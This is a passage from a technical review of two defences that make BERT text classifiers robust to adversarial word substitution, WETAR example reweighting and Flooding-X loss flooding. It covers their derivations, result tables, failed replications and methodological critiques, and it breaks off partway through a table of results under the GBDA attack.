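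Suppose a batch has four examples with dot products of 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and 0. Clipping sets the third to zero, and dividing by the sum, 0.8, gives weights of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. For a small learning rate, an update lowers the validation loss by about $\tau\sum_i w_i a_i$. This is $0.5\tau$ with the learned weights and $0.125\tau$ with equal weights, so the reweighted update lowers the loss about four times as much. However, it uses only two of the four examples and depends mostly on one, which makes the direction of training noisier.

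Weights do not carry over from one step to the next. A text can have a weight of zero in one pass through the data and a large weight in the next, depending on the current parameters and on which validation texts are in the batch.

Ren and colleagues proved that the validation loss never rises during training if the learning rate is small enough and every step uses the whole validation set. The proof does not cover WETAR as Xu and colleagues ran it, because they used a sample of the validation set at each step. Even if the validation loss were certain to fall, the classifier might not be robust, because an attacker can search for altered texts that are not in the validation set.

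### Where the attacks come in

Xu and colleagues kept this procedure but changed the validation set. They held out a random tenth of the training data and, by default, attacked half of the held-out texts to make adversarial examples, normally with TextFooler. Each adversarial example kept the label of its original and went into the same validation batch as the original, so the validation gradient reflected both clean accuracy and robustness.

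The training set contains only clean examples. Adversarial examples in the validation set still influence every update, because they help determine the validation gradient and hence the weights. But the classifier never trains on them directly, so the rare synonyms that TextFooler inserts do not appear in the weighted loss unless they also occur in the clean training texts.

The method has two versions. In the static version, WETAR-S, the developer attacks the validation texts once, before training, and uses the results throughout. This takes little compute, but the altered texts were chosen to fool an earlier classifier, whereas a real attacker would search for weaknesses in the finished one. In the dynamic version, WETAR-D, the developer attacks the current classifier again as training goes on. Xu and colleagues describe doing this at every step, but in their experiments they did it after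 every one or two epochs (passes through the training data).

The static version needs far fewer attacks than augmentation. Attacking a tenth of SST-2 would take about 600,000 queries, compared with about six million for the whole dataset. The dynamic version loses much of this advantage because it repeats the attack several times against a classifier that becomes harder to fool.

Xu and colleagues also use the weights to decide when to stop training. After each epoch, they add up the weights each training example received and scale the totals to sum to one. They compare this distribution with the previous epoch's using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much weight would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They preferred it to the more common KL divergence because many weights are zero, which KL divergence handles badly. When the distance has not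 shrunk for several epochs, they keep the first model from the stable period.

With the static version on MR, the distribution began to settle after eight epochs. The dynamic version fluctuated more, and its accuracy under attack sometimes fell late in training. Xu and colleagues suspect that by then TextFooler could fool the classifier only with texts very different from the originals, and that these texts were a poor guide for training. The selection rule needs no extra attacks, but Xu and colleagues justified it with plots that included accuracy on attacked test texts, so it was not developed independently of the test results.

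### Results on three datasets

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, AG News and MR for ten epochs with each method. They report averages over three runs but not the spread between runs. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler, the attack they also used to build the validation set and augment the training data.

| Accuracy (%) | SST-2 clean | SST-2 attacked | AG News clean | AG News attacked | MR clean | MR attacked |
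|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 93.2 | 5.6 | 94.3 | 19.6 | 87.2 | 8.3 |
| FreeLB | 93.9 | 8.5 | 94.9 | 28.0 | 88.0 | 8.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 92.9 | 14.2 | 95.1 | 32.0 | 88.3 | 11.9 |
| Augmentation | 89.5 | 17.8 | 94.6 | 41.1 | 85.1 | 14.3 |
| WETAR-S | 92.9 | 26.2 | 94.1 | 47.7 | 86.6 | 30.4 |
| WETAR-D | 93.4 | 29.6 | 94.2 | 54.4 | 86.2 | 24.9 |

The better version of WETAR raised accuracy under attack by 24 points on SST-2, 35 on AG News and 22 on MR. It beat augmentation by at least 11 points on every dataset and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. After TextFooler's changes, the classifier still mislabelled most of the film-review sentences it had originally labelled correctly.

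The gains were similar under BERT-Attack, where the better version raised accuracy from 6.2% to 31.4% on SST-2 and from 22.9% to 57.5% on AG News. TextFooler also made more queries against WETAR-D, and the average on SST-2 rose from 89 to 153. The higher query count is not independent evidence of robustness, because a failed attack usually tries more words before it gives up.

The dynamic version did better on SST-2 and AG News, and the static version did better on MR. Xu and colleagues suggest that MR is too small to provide enough training steps for the dynamic version. However, they used batches of 8 on MR and 32 on the other datasets, which gave MR about 1,000 steps per epoch, compared with 1,900 for SST-2. The difference in steps was much smaller than the difference in dataset size.

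The lead over FreeLB++ is less certain than the table suggests, because it may depend on the limits placed on the attacker. Later that year, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested other defences both with and without the limits that Li and colleagues had recommended in their benchmark. Accuracy under TextFooler changed as follows:

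| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | SST-2, no added limits | SST-2, with limits | AG News, no added limits | AG News, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 11.8 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 23.9 |
| FreeLB++ | 13.3 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 47.6 |

The limits improved FreeLB++'s result by about 20 points on each dataset, roughly twice as much as for undefended BERT. This may partly explain why FreeLB++ did so much better on AG News in the benchmark than in the WETAR experiments. The WETAR paper's results for FreeLB++ are much closer to those without the added limits. Xu and colleagues did not publish a comparison with the limits in place, so it is unclear how much of WETAR's lead would remain. That comparison would be more informative, because the limits are meant to exclude texts whose meaning has changed.

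### Transfer to other attacks

Augmentation tends to work best against the attack that produced the extra training texts. Xu and colleagues used MR to test whether WETAR had the same weakness. They built the validation set with TextFooler, BERT-Attack or TextBugger, then ran five attacks on each resulting classifier. Two of the five, PWWS and DeepWordBug, were not used in training. DeepWordBug changes characters instead of replacing whole words.

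| Method and attack used in training | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, TextFooler | 14.3 | 11.3 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 23.9 |
| Augmentation, BERT-Attack | 8.6 | 24.1 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 19.7 |
| Augmentation, TextBugger | 8.7 | 10.9 | 29.4 | 26.3 | 14.5 |
| WETAR-S, TextFooler | 30.4 | 31.7 | 48.1 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| WETAR-S, BERT-Attack | 32.1 | 32.4 | 48.1 | 41.4 | 43.4 |
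| WETAR-S, TextBugger | 22.6 | 27.0 | 43.3 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| WETAR-D, TextFooler | 24.9 | 28.4 | 48.7 | 38.9 | 39.2 |
| WETAR-D, BERT-Attack | 26.0 | 28.0 | 45.6 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| WETAR-D, TextBugger | 29.8 | 32.1 | 48.3 | 40.8 | 41.2 |

Under each attack, even the worst WETAR model did better than the best augmented one. The WETAR models also showed little sign of specialising in the attack used for validation. The static model that did best against TextFooler had BERT-Attack examples in its validation set, and the best dynamic model had TextBugger examples. If WETAR worked mainly by conveying information about a particular attack, validating and testing with the same attack should have helped more.

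However, all five attacks use the classifier's probabilities to identify promising changes. If those probabilities misdirected one attack, they could misdirect the others, so good results across the table do not rule out gradient masking.

Xu and colleagues also combined WETAR with augmentation by adding adversarial examples to the training set and weighting them along with the clean texts. Under TextFooler, the static combination reached an accuracy of 36.4% on SST-2, 55.5% on AG News and 33.3% on MR. The dynamic combination reached 49.4%, 58.4% and 25.9%, which was 20 points better than WETAR-D alone on SST-2 but only one point better on MR. At least on SST-2, reweighting did not replace the benefit of training on altered texts. Xu and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the combined models, although augmentation alone had lowered it by nearly four points on SST-2.

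### Large weights near the other class

To see which examples the method gave the most weight, Xu and colleagues plotted BERT's summary vector for each SST-2 training text in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together. They coloured each point by its average weight during training. Many examples had weights at or near zero. The texts with the largest weights tended to lie close to texts of the other class.

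*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a similar pattern for images, with low weights for those that show a well-centred object on a plain background and high weights for those that show only part of an object or an ambiguous scene.

The formula for the weights explains much of this. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. For cross-entropy loss with two classes, the length of the gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.01 for a text classified correctly with 99% confidence and 0.40 for one classified correctly with 60% confidence. If the gradients are otherwise alike, the less certain text receives 40 times the weight.

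Texts with wrong labels can have large gradients too, but these often point against the validation gradient, and clipping then sets the texts' weights to zero. WETAR can therefore favour difficult examples without favouring every example with a high loss. This is how the original method handled noisy labels and rare classes at the same time.

Giving more weight to texts near the boundary could plausibly improve robustness, because if training moves the boundary further from these texts, an attacker may need more replacements to cross it. The plot does not establish that this happened. t-SNE can distort distances, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the texts were from the boundary or test whether the highly weighted ones caused the gain. The formula would also favour uncertain texts even if the validation set contained no adversarial examples.

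### The validation set without adversarial examples

Xu and colleagues varied the share of adversarial examples in the validation set from zero to 50%. They used BERT-Attack to create these examples and TextFooler to test the finished classifiers. The share made little difference over most of the range, but too many adversarial examples reduced both clean accuracy and robustness. To their surprise, the method made the classifier more robust even when the validation set contained only clean texts.

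The paper plots this result without giving the exact gain, and it names the dataset as SST-2 in the text but MR in the caption. SST-2 is almost certainly correct, because the plot's clean accuracy axis runs from 90% to 95%, and WETAR's clean accuracy was about 93% on SST-2 but only 86% to 87% on MR.

Xu and colleagues added adversarial examples to the validation set to guide the choice of weights. If WETAR still works without these examples, at least part of its benefit must come from something else. Their explanation is that reweighting prevents the classifier from overfitting to the training set. An association between a word and a label that holds only in the training texts does not help on held-out texts, so examples that teach it should tend to receive less weight. This would fit the idea that brittleness comes partly from such spurious associations.

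The particular weights may also matter less than the fact that they are unequal and keep changing. Ren and colleagues tested random weights in their image experiments. They drew a number from a normal distribution for each example, replaced negative numbers with zero, and scaled the rest to add up to one, so about half the examples in each batch had no influence. The table gives test accuracy after they corrupted 40% of the labels. In the first two columns, the wrong labels were spread over all the classes, and in the last two, they were all the same "background" class. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

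| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, spread | CIFAR-100, spread | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with spread-out errors, random weights achieved 95% of the improvement from learned weights, without any validation images. Ren and colleagues suggested that random weights "act as a strong regularizer", meaning they make it harder for the network to memorise individual training examples. The validation set may have had a similar effect. Performance in the background experiment stopped improving beyond about 100 validation images and was only two points lower with 15.

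But when all the wrong labels were for the same class, learned weights beat random weights by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 points on CIFAR-100. Learned weights seem to matter most when the training data have a systematic bias that the validation set does not share. WETAR's clean validation set is a random tenth of the original training set, so it has the same biases. It can reveal associations that arose by chance in the other nine-tenths, but not those present throughout the dataset. Adversarial examples could in principle reveal more, so it is puzzling that adding them changed so little.

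Work on other learned weights gives more reason to expect the validation set to matter. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) compared several reweighting methods and found that a standard two-level method was among the worst. It concludes that the developer must also optimise the choice of validation set. The study was not about word substitutions, so it does not contradict Xu and colleagues, but it makes it harder to explain why the contents of the validation set seem not to affect WETAR.

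A simple control could separate these possibilities by shuffling WETAR's computed weights among the examples in each batch. This would keep the same weights, including the zeros, but remove their connection with the validation gradient. If the shuffled weights gave the same robustness, the learned choice of examples would not be the cause of the robustness. Xu and colleagues ran neither this test nor one with random weights.

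The classifier's confidence is another possible cause. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested a defence that divides the logits by a temperature of 10 during training and treats every example alike. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.6% to 41.6% on SST-2 and from 3.9% to 35.3% on MR, with almost no change in clean accuracy. These gains are larger than WETAR's, although the experiments are not directly comparable, partly because Wang and Lin trained on only 6,920 sentences from SST-2. A method can therefore greatly improve accuracy under TextFooler without identifying any useful examples.

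Temperature affects the probabilities that TextFooler relies on, so part of that improvement could come from misleading its search. The same could be true of WETAR, because repeatedly giving some examples zero weight may change the classifier's confidence, which Xu and colleagues did not report.

### Cost and missing tests

Ren and colleagues estimated that their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. It needs forward and backward passes for both the training and validation batches, another pass to differentiate through the trial update, and a final backward pass for the real update. Xu and colleagues give the same theoretical estimate for WETAR.

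On SST-2 and AG News, however, Xu and colleagues used 256 validation texts for every 32 training texts, to strengthen the guidance from the validation set. Processing that many texts takes about as much computation as eight ordinary updates. WETAR therefore probably needs closer to ten times the computation of ordinary training, not counting the attacks needed to build the validation set. They published no timings. For comparison, Liu and colleagues found that PGD with five steps took about five times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

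The experiments used only standard attacks, none of them adapted to WETAR. An adaptive attack would not need the example weights, since they are used only in training. In research on images, *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that attackers gained nothing from knowing how a defence weighted its training examples. A label-only attack, which ignores the classifier's probabilities, would be a more useful test of WETAR. If accuracy fell sharply under such an attack, gradient masking would probably explain much of the original gain.

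Xu and colleagues tested only BERT, not larger language models, for which the extra passes would require much more computation. They also did not include long reviews.

No independent replication of WETAR appears to have been published by December 2026. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark of seven defences did not include WETAR. Xu, Li and colleagues also left it out of their baselines, although six of the seven researchers had worked on WETAR. Their new defence perturbs the network's parameters during training instead of weighting examples. The best result in their AG News comparison without the added limits on TextFooler was 32.0%, and they do not discuss the difference from the 54.4% reported for WETAR-D earlier that year.

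## Flooding-X: keeping the training loss above a floor, and a replication that disagreed

WETAR computes a separate weight for every text at every training step, whereas flooding gives all the texts in a batch the same weight and changes only whether the step lowers or raises the loss. Flooding takes one extra line of code and needs neither attacks nor a validation gradient. Liu and colleagues found that their version, Flooding-X, more than tripled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2. A year later, Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested flooding on the same dataset and found no benefit.

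### Turning the gradient around

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, introduced flooding to reduce overfitting, with no thought of attacks. A large network can classify every training example correctly and still go on lowering its training loss, by pushing the probabilities of the correct classes ever closer to 100%. They suspected that this last stage does more harm than good. To prevent it, they replaced the loss $J$ of each batch with

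$$\tilde{J} = |J - b| + b$$

where $b$ is the flood level. With $b = 0.10$, a batch loss of 0.25 stays at 0.25. A batch loss of 0.04 becomes $|0.04 - 0.10| + 0.10 = 0.16$, and the only way to lower that number is to raise the original loss. The gradient therefore changes sign at the floor:

$$\nabla \tilde{J} = \begin{cases} +\nabla J & \text{if } J > b \\ -\nabla J & \text{if } J < b \end{cases}$$

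Flooding gives every text in a batch of $n$ the same weight, which is $+1/n$ when the batch loss is above the floor and $-1/n$ when it is below. Flooding depends on negative weights, whereas WETAR clips them to zero because they can make training unstable.

A flood level of 0.10 corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for the correct class, since $e^{-0.10} = 0.905$. A level of 0.05 corresponds to 95%, and 0.0125 to 99%. A classifier can therefore stay at the floor and still get every training text right. In most of Ishida and colleagues' experiments, the flood level that did best on validation data left the training error at or near zero.

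Using one gradient sign for a whole batch can raise the loss on a text that the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose 31 texts in a batch of 32 have a loss of 0.01 and one misclassified text has a loss of 1.6. The average is 0.06, which is below a floor of 0.10, so the next step raises the loss on all 32 texts, including the misclassified one. Measured at the logits, that text contributes about 72% of the summed length of the 32 gradients, so the step mostly makes the classifier worse at the one text it still needed to learn.

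*iFlood* proposes applying the floor to each example instead of to the batch average. In the example, this would push the 31 easy texts up and the misclassified one down. The paper also reports that ordinary flooding is unstable and that its implementation departs from its stated objective. Ishida and colleagues had already noted a gap of this kind. They wanted to keep the loss on the whole training set near $b$, but the software applies the formula to one batch at a time. For $M$ batches of equal size with losses $J_1, \dots, J_M$,

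$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J_m - b\right| + b \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(|J_m - b| + b\bigr)$$

Two batches with losses of 0.04 and 0.16 average exactly 0.10, so the left side is at its minimum and training on it would change nothing. The right side is 0.16, and training on it raises the loss of the first batch and lowers the loss of the second. Flooding by batches therefore pushes every batch toward the same loss, which is stricter than constraining only the average.

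Flooding mostly gave image classifiers small benefits. Test accuracy rose from 98.45% to 98.76% on MNIST's handwritten digits and from 88.05% to 89.61% on CIFAR-10 with augmented images, but fell slightly on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without augmentation. Flooding helped more when Ishida and colleagues flipped some labels in artificial two-class data. On one of these datasets, with 10% of the labels wrong, it raised accuracy from 78.5% to 85.8%. But early stopping alone, which keeps the model with the best validation accuracy, gave much of that gain. With early stopping, accuracy was 83.9% without flooding and 85.1% with it.

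### The argument from flatness

Ishida and colleagues expected a flooded model's parameters to drift randomly at a roughly constant loss until they reached a flat region, where small changes to them barely affect the loss. Liu and colleagues used a short derivation based on this idea to explain why flooding should also help against attacks.

Suppose the loss is close to the floor, so that the software takes one step down and then one step up. Let $g(\theta) = \nabla J(\theta)$ be the gradient and $\tau$ the learning rate:

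$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tau g(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 + \tau g(\theta_1)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 - \tau g(\theta_0) + \tau g\bigl(\theta_0 - \tau g(\theta_0)\bigr)$$

For a small learning rate, $g(\theta_0 - \tau g) \approx g - \tau H g$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ and everything on the right is evaluated at $\theta_0$. The two terms of size $\tau$ cancel. Since $\nabla \|g\|^2 = 2Hg$, what remains is

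$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \tau^2 H g = \theta_0 - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla \|g(\theta_0)\|^2$$

The two steps together act like one step of gradient descent on the squared length of the gradient, with a learning rate of $\tau^2/2$. A short gradient means the loss is locally flat, and Liu and colleagues cite several studies that link flatness to robustness.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that both steps use the same loss. In training, each step uses a new batch. If the step down uses batch $A$ and the step up uses batch $B$, the same expansion gives

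$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \tau (g_A - g_B) - \tau^2 H_B\, g_A$$

The terms of size $\tau$ no longer cancel, and for small learning rates they outweigh the flattening term. For example, suppose a model with one parameter has losses $J_A = 2\theta^2$ and $J_B = 2(\theta - 0.05)^2$ on two batches, and starts at $\theta = 0.25$ with a flood level of 0.10. Batch $A$ has a loss of 0.125, which is above the flood level, so the model takes a descent step on it. Batch $B$ has a loss of about 0.08, which is below the level, so the model takes an ascent step. With a learning rate of 0.001, the difference between the two gradients moves $\theta$ by 0.0002, while the flattening term moves it by 0.000004, one-fiftieth as much.

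These differences would average out if flooding chose at random which batches to raise the loss on and which to lower it on. But it lowers the loss on high-loss batches and raises it on low-loss ones, so the larger effect is to even out the losses between batches. That may be useful, but it is a form of reweighting, not a search for flat regions.

The flattening term is even smaller in fine-tuning, where a typical BERT learning rate of 0.00002 makes $\tau^2/2$ equal to $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers normally fine-tune BERT with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries over part of the previous steps.

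Ishida and colleagues' own measurements fit the derivation poorly. They compared gradient lengths in image classifiers trained with and without flooding. The derivation concerns the training loss, and on that loss the flooded models often had longer gradients. This is expected, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the classifier's predicted probability for every training label approaches one. On the test loss, gradients became shorter as the flooded models improved, and plots of the loss around the final parameters were also flatter. Flooding may therefore lead to regions where the loss on new examples is flatter, but not for the reason the derivation gives.

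Flatness in the parameters is also different from flatness in the inputs, and an attacker changes only the inputs. The two kinds of flatness are related, because changing a word vector has the same effect on the first layer as some change to that layer's parameters. But a loss that is flat on average over the training texts can still be steep for one text and one replacement word.

Liu and colleagues did test the inputs directly, by adding random noise to the word vectors of SST-2 sentences and plotting how the loss changed. Flooding-X gave the smoothest curve, ahead of the adversarially trained models. This is better evidence than the derivation, but random noise is a mild test. A model can tolerate typical changes and still fail on the most damaging word replacements, which are the ones TextFooler searches for.

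### Choosing the flood level by gradient accordance

The flood level is hard to choose. If it is too high, the model never learns the task, and if it is too low, flooding hardly affects training. Liu and colleagues found that slight changes in the level greatly changed BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2. Ishida and colleagues chose the level by doing a full training run for each candidate and comparing the resulting models on validation data.

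Flooding-X is ordinary flooding with a shortcut for this choice. Liu and colleagues assumed that the best level is the training loss at the moment when the model is about to overfit. To find that moment, they measure whether learning from one part of the data still helps with the rest. If the software takes a small step to lower the loss on example 1, the loss on example 2 changes by approximately

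$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\tau\, g_1^\top g_2$$

As with WETAR's weights, a positive dot product means that learning from one example helps with the other, but here both examples come from the training set.

Comparing all pairs of examples would take too much computation, so Liu and colleagues compare groups. They split each batch by class and compute one gradient per class. For two batches $B_s$ and $B_t$ and $k$ classes, they average the cosine between gradients of different classes:

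$$S(B_s, B_t) = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \cos\bigl(g_s^{\,i},\, g_t^{\,j}\bigr)$$

They then combine the scores for all pairs of batches in an epoch, or in part of one, and call the result gradient accordance:

$$A = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{s < t} S(B_s, B_t)$$

When $A$ changes sign, Flooding-X takes the training loss from that part of the epoch and searches the resulting narrow range for the flood level.

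Their paper is inconsistent about which sign marks overfitting. They define the criterion so that a positive value means the batches are learning in step and a negative one means the model has overfitted. In their results, however, they report that the value changes from negative to positive at about the point where the test loss starts to rise. The plot's caption contains both versions, describing the model as overfitted above zero but the change as going from positive to negative.

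The formula itself suggests that the change from negative to positive is the one they observed. Consider the output layer of a classifier with two classes. If two texts belong to different classes and have summary vectors $h$ and $h'$, the dot product of their gradients for this layer's weights is

$$-2(1 - p)(1 - p')\, h^\top h'$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct classes. Early in training, the summary vectors of all texts are fairly similar, so $h^\top h'$ is positive and the gradients conflict. As the classifier learns to separate the classes, their vectors can come to point in opposite directions, which makes the product positive. This covers only one of BERT's layers. But it raises the possibility that gradient accordance detects when the classes have separated, and that this merely happens at around the same time as overfitting.

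The confusion matters for anyone trying to repeat the work. If accordance is negative early in training, someone who follows the definition and looks for the first negative value will set the floor far too high, because the loss is still high at that point. Liu and colleagues do not list the flood levels they used for each dataset, so readers cannot use them to resolve the confusion.

### Results with Flooding-X

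Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs with each method and evaluated the model from the last epoch. They attacked the full test sets of SST-2 and MRPC and 800 texts from each of the other datasets. TAVAT has no results for the two sentence-pair tasks.

| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 10.8 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
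| PGD | 16.6 | 37.2 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 6.9 |
| FreeLB | 15.4 | 32.3 | 29.5 | 23.3 | 8.2 |
| TAVAT | 19.6 | 39.7 | 27.6 | – | – |
| InfoBERT | 18.6 | 29.2 | 27.4 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| Flooding | 26.4 | 38.8 | 39.5 | 24.8 | 15.9 |
| Flooding-X | 34.9 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 27.9 | 19.9 |

Flooding-X raised accuracy under attack by 24 points on SST-2, 22 on AG News and 23 on QNLI, without lowering clean accuracy on any dataset. It beat every form of adversarial training on four of the five datasets. On QNLI it was 0.2 points behind PGD, or about two texts out of 800. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gradient accordance changing so gradually on QNLI that they could not tell when overfitting began.

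Flooding-X also improved accuracy under other attacks. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 27.7% under BERT-Attack and from 41.3% to 51.7% under TextBugger. PGD did better than Flooding-X on AG News under BERT-Attack (32.8% against 27.4%) and on QNLI under TextBugger (33.8% against 29.5%).

Flooding and Flooding-X minimise the same loss function and differ only in the flood level $b$. For plain flooding, Liu and colleagues tried levels in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result for each dataset. Flooding-X did better on all five datasets, although its levels came from a narrower range. If "best" means the highest accuracy under attack, the 8.5-point advantage on SST-2 must come from a level between two steps of 0.01 or from random variation between training runs. If it means the highest clean accuracy, the two methods had different selection rules, and the comparison gives little evidence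 about gradient accordance. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, which would help to decide between these explanations.

The clean accuracy on IMDB is also odd. It was 95.0% for undefended BERT, 95.0% with plain flooding and 97.5% with Flooding-X. Halving the errors on unaltered reviews seems too large an effect for a small change in the flood level.

Speed is the method's clearest advantage. One pass over the QNLI training set took 1,193 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 1,222 with flooding, 5,571 with PGD and 12,077 with InfoBERT. Wang and Lin later measured similar ratios with RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. On SST-2, Flooding-X took 1.2 times as long as ordinary training and PGD 6.3 times. Liu and colleagues' timings exclude the search for a flood level. A search over ten levels on SST-2 would take longer than one run of InfoBERT, the slowest method they timed.

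The improvement came late in training. On SST-2, Flooding-X was about as accurate under attack by epoch 5 as ordinary fine-tuning was at the end of training. Its accuracy under attack rose steeply from epoch 7, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the growing number of batches whose loss was falling below the floor. This makes sense, because flooding has no effect on a batch until its loss reaches the floor. A shorter training run might therefore show little or no benefit.

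Their description of these curves implies that the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning also became more robust during training, or at least no less robust. If overfitting were the main cause of BERT's weakness, its accuracy under attack should have fallen after the test loss began to rise. Flooding may therefore help for a reason other than preventing overfitting. For example, the floor on the loss may limit the classifier's confidence, which could interfere with the attack's search.

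### Zhu and Rao's replication

Zhu and Rao wanted to combine flooding with adversarial training, and first tested flooding alone. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with three flood levels, which they say follow Liu and colleagues, and attacked each model with TextFooler.

| Flood level | None | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | 7.00 | 4.93 | 7.49 | 4.13 |
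| Clean accuracy (%) | 91.97 | 91.82 | 91.76 | 91.97 |

They tested on 872 sentences, so the undefended model withstood the attack on about 61 of them, the best flooded model on about 65, and the worst flooded model on 36. Robustness showed no trend with the flood level. They concluded that flooding does not improve robustness by itself, and stated that this contradicts the earlier paper.

The experiment is small, with one training run per figure and only three flood levels. The caption names FreeLB as the adversarial training method, although the text makes clear that these models had no adversarial training. But random variation in the choice of test sentences cannot explain the conflict. If a model's true accuracy under attack were 34.9%, the standard error on 872 sentences would be 1.6 points, and a result of 7.5% would be about 17 standard errors too low.

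### Sixteen more comparisons

Wang and Lin reran Flooding-X in their 2025 benchmark, on four datasets and with four pre-trained models. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later network of similar design) and BGE-M3 (a newer one with 567 million parameters). In SciTail, one of the datasets, the task is to decide whether one science sentence follows from another. The table gives the change in accuracy under TextFooler, in percentage points, compared with the same model without a defence.

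| Change with Flooding-X | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +5.1 | +1.5 | +5.2 | +5.2 |
| RoBERTa | −2.4 | +1.0 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| DeBERTa | −1.2 | −3.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| BGE-M3 | −2.1 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +4.0 |

Wang and Lin write that Flooding-X consistently did worse than the other defences and that this agrees with Zhu and Rao, but their results are slightly more favourable to Flooding-X than that. With BERT, the only model that Liu and colleagues used, Flooding-X improved accuracy under attack on all four datasets, by about four points on average. On SST-2 it reached 11.6%, more than PGD, FreeLB or TAVAT did in the same benchmark. But the average change with the other three models was close to zero, and even with BERT the gain on SST-2 was about a fifth of the gain Liu and colleagues reported.

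With flooding, RoBERTa's accuracy under attack did not change on one multiple-choice test of common sense and fell by 0.8 points on another. Wang and Lin suggest that flooding fails because it treats all examples alike and keeps the model from learning finer distinctions between classes, but they did not test this explanation.

### What could explain the disagreement

The three groups ran similar experiments on SST-2, but with differences that might matter.

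| | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and Rao | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 67,000 | about 60,600 | 6,920 |
| Test sentences attacked | 1,800 | 872 | 1,821 |
| Epochs | 10 | not stated | 4 |
| Flood levels | not stated | 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05 | not stated |
| Accuracy under TextFooler, undefended BERT | 10.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| The same with flooding | 26.4% and 34.9% | 4.1% to 7.5% | 11.6% |

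The attack probably doesn't explain the disagreement. All three groups ran TextFooler through the TextAttack toolkit, and the results for their undefended models differ by only about four points. Their test sets differ in size but contain the same kind of sentence.

Training length could explain much of Wang and Lin's result. Their models processed about 28,000 sentences, counting repeats, whereas Liu and colleagues' processed 670,000. If the benefit appears only after epoch 7 of a long run, four epochs on a tenth of the data might be too few for the loss to stay near the floor. Wang and Lin's temperature defence did produce a large gain in the same four epochs, raising BERT's accuracy to 41.6%, but unlike flooding, it acts from the first step.

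The same explanation is less convincing for Zhu and Rao. They do not give the number of epochs for this experiment, but most of their learning curves cover about 10 epochs and some cover 100. If they did stop early, the loss may rarely have reached a floor as low as 0.0125, and the three flooded models would have been little more than repeats of ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhu and Rao may also have missed the right flood level. They report levels above 0.05 only in combination with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues found the method very sensitive to the level, so a good one could lie above 0.05 or between the levels that Zhu and Rao tried. If so, the two results are compatible, but the defence works at one level and fails at the next, so it needs a reliable way to choose the level. The published description of how to choose it contradicts itself.

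Choosing the flood level by its test results would inflate the original figures, but probably not by enough to explain gains of 16 or 24 points. Accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across Zhu and Rao's four runs. If the flood level made no real difference, reporting the best of ten runs, each at a different level, would overstate accuracy by about 2.5 points on average. The variation may be greater at higher accuracies, but it would have to be several times greater to produce gains that large.

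Liu and colleagues also used different software. They implemented their models in MindSpore, a less common framework, while the other two groups used pre-trained weights from the Hugging Face library. Differences in the optimiser or in how the software handles probabilities could affect an attack that relies on small changes in the output. No published experiment isolates the effect of the software.

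Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, list Flooding-X as a baseline with 40.5% on IMDB and 42.4% on AG News under TextFooler. They took these figures from the original paper and did not rerun the experiment, so the agreement is not new evidence for the original results.

However, Yang and colleagues tested Flooding-X with another attack, GBDA, which has full access to the network. GBDA uses the network's gradients to adjust probabilities over possible words until texts drawn from them fool the classifier, rather than trying replacement words one by one.

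| Accuracy under GBDA (%) | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16.3 |
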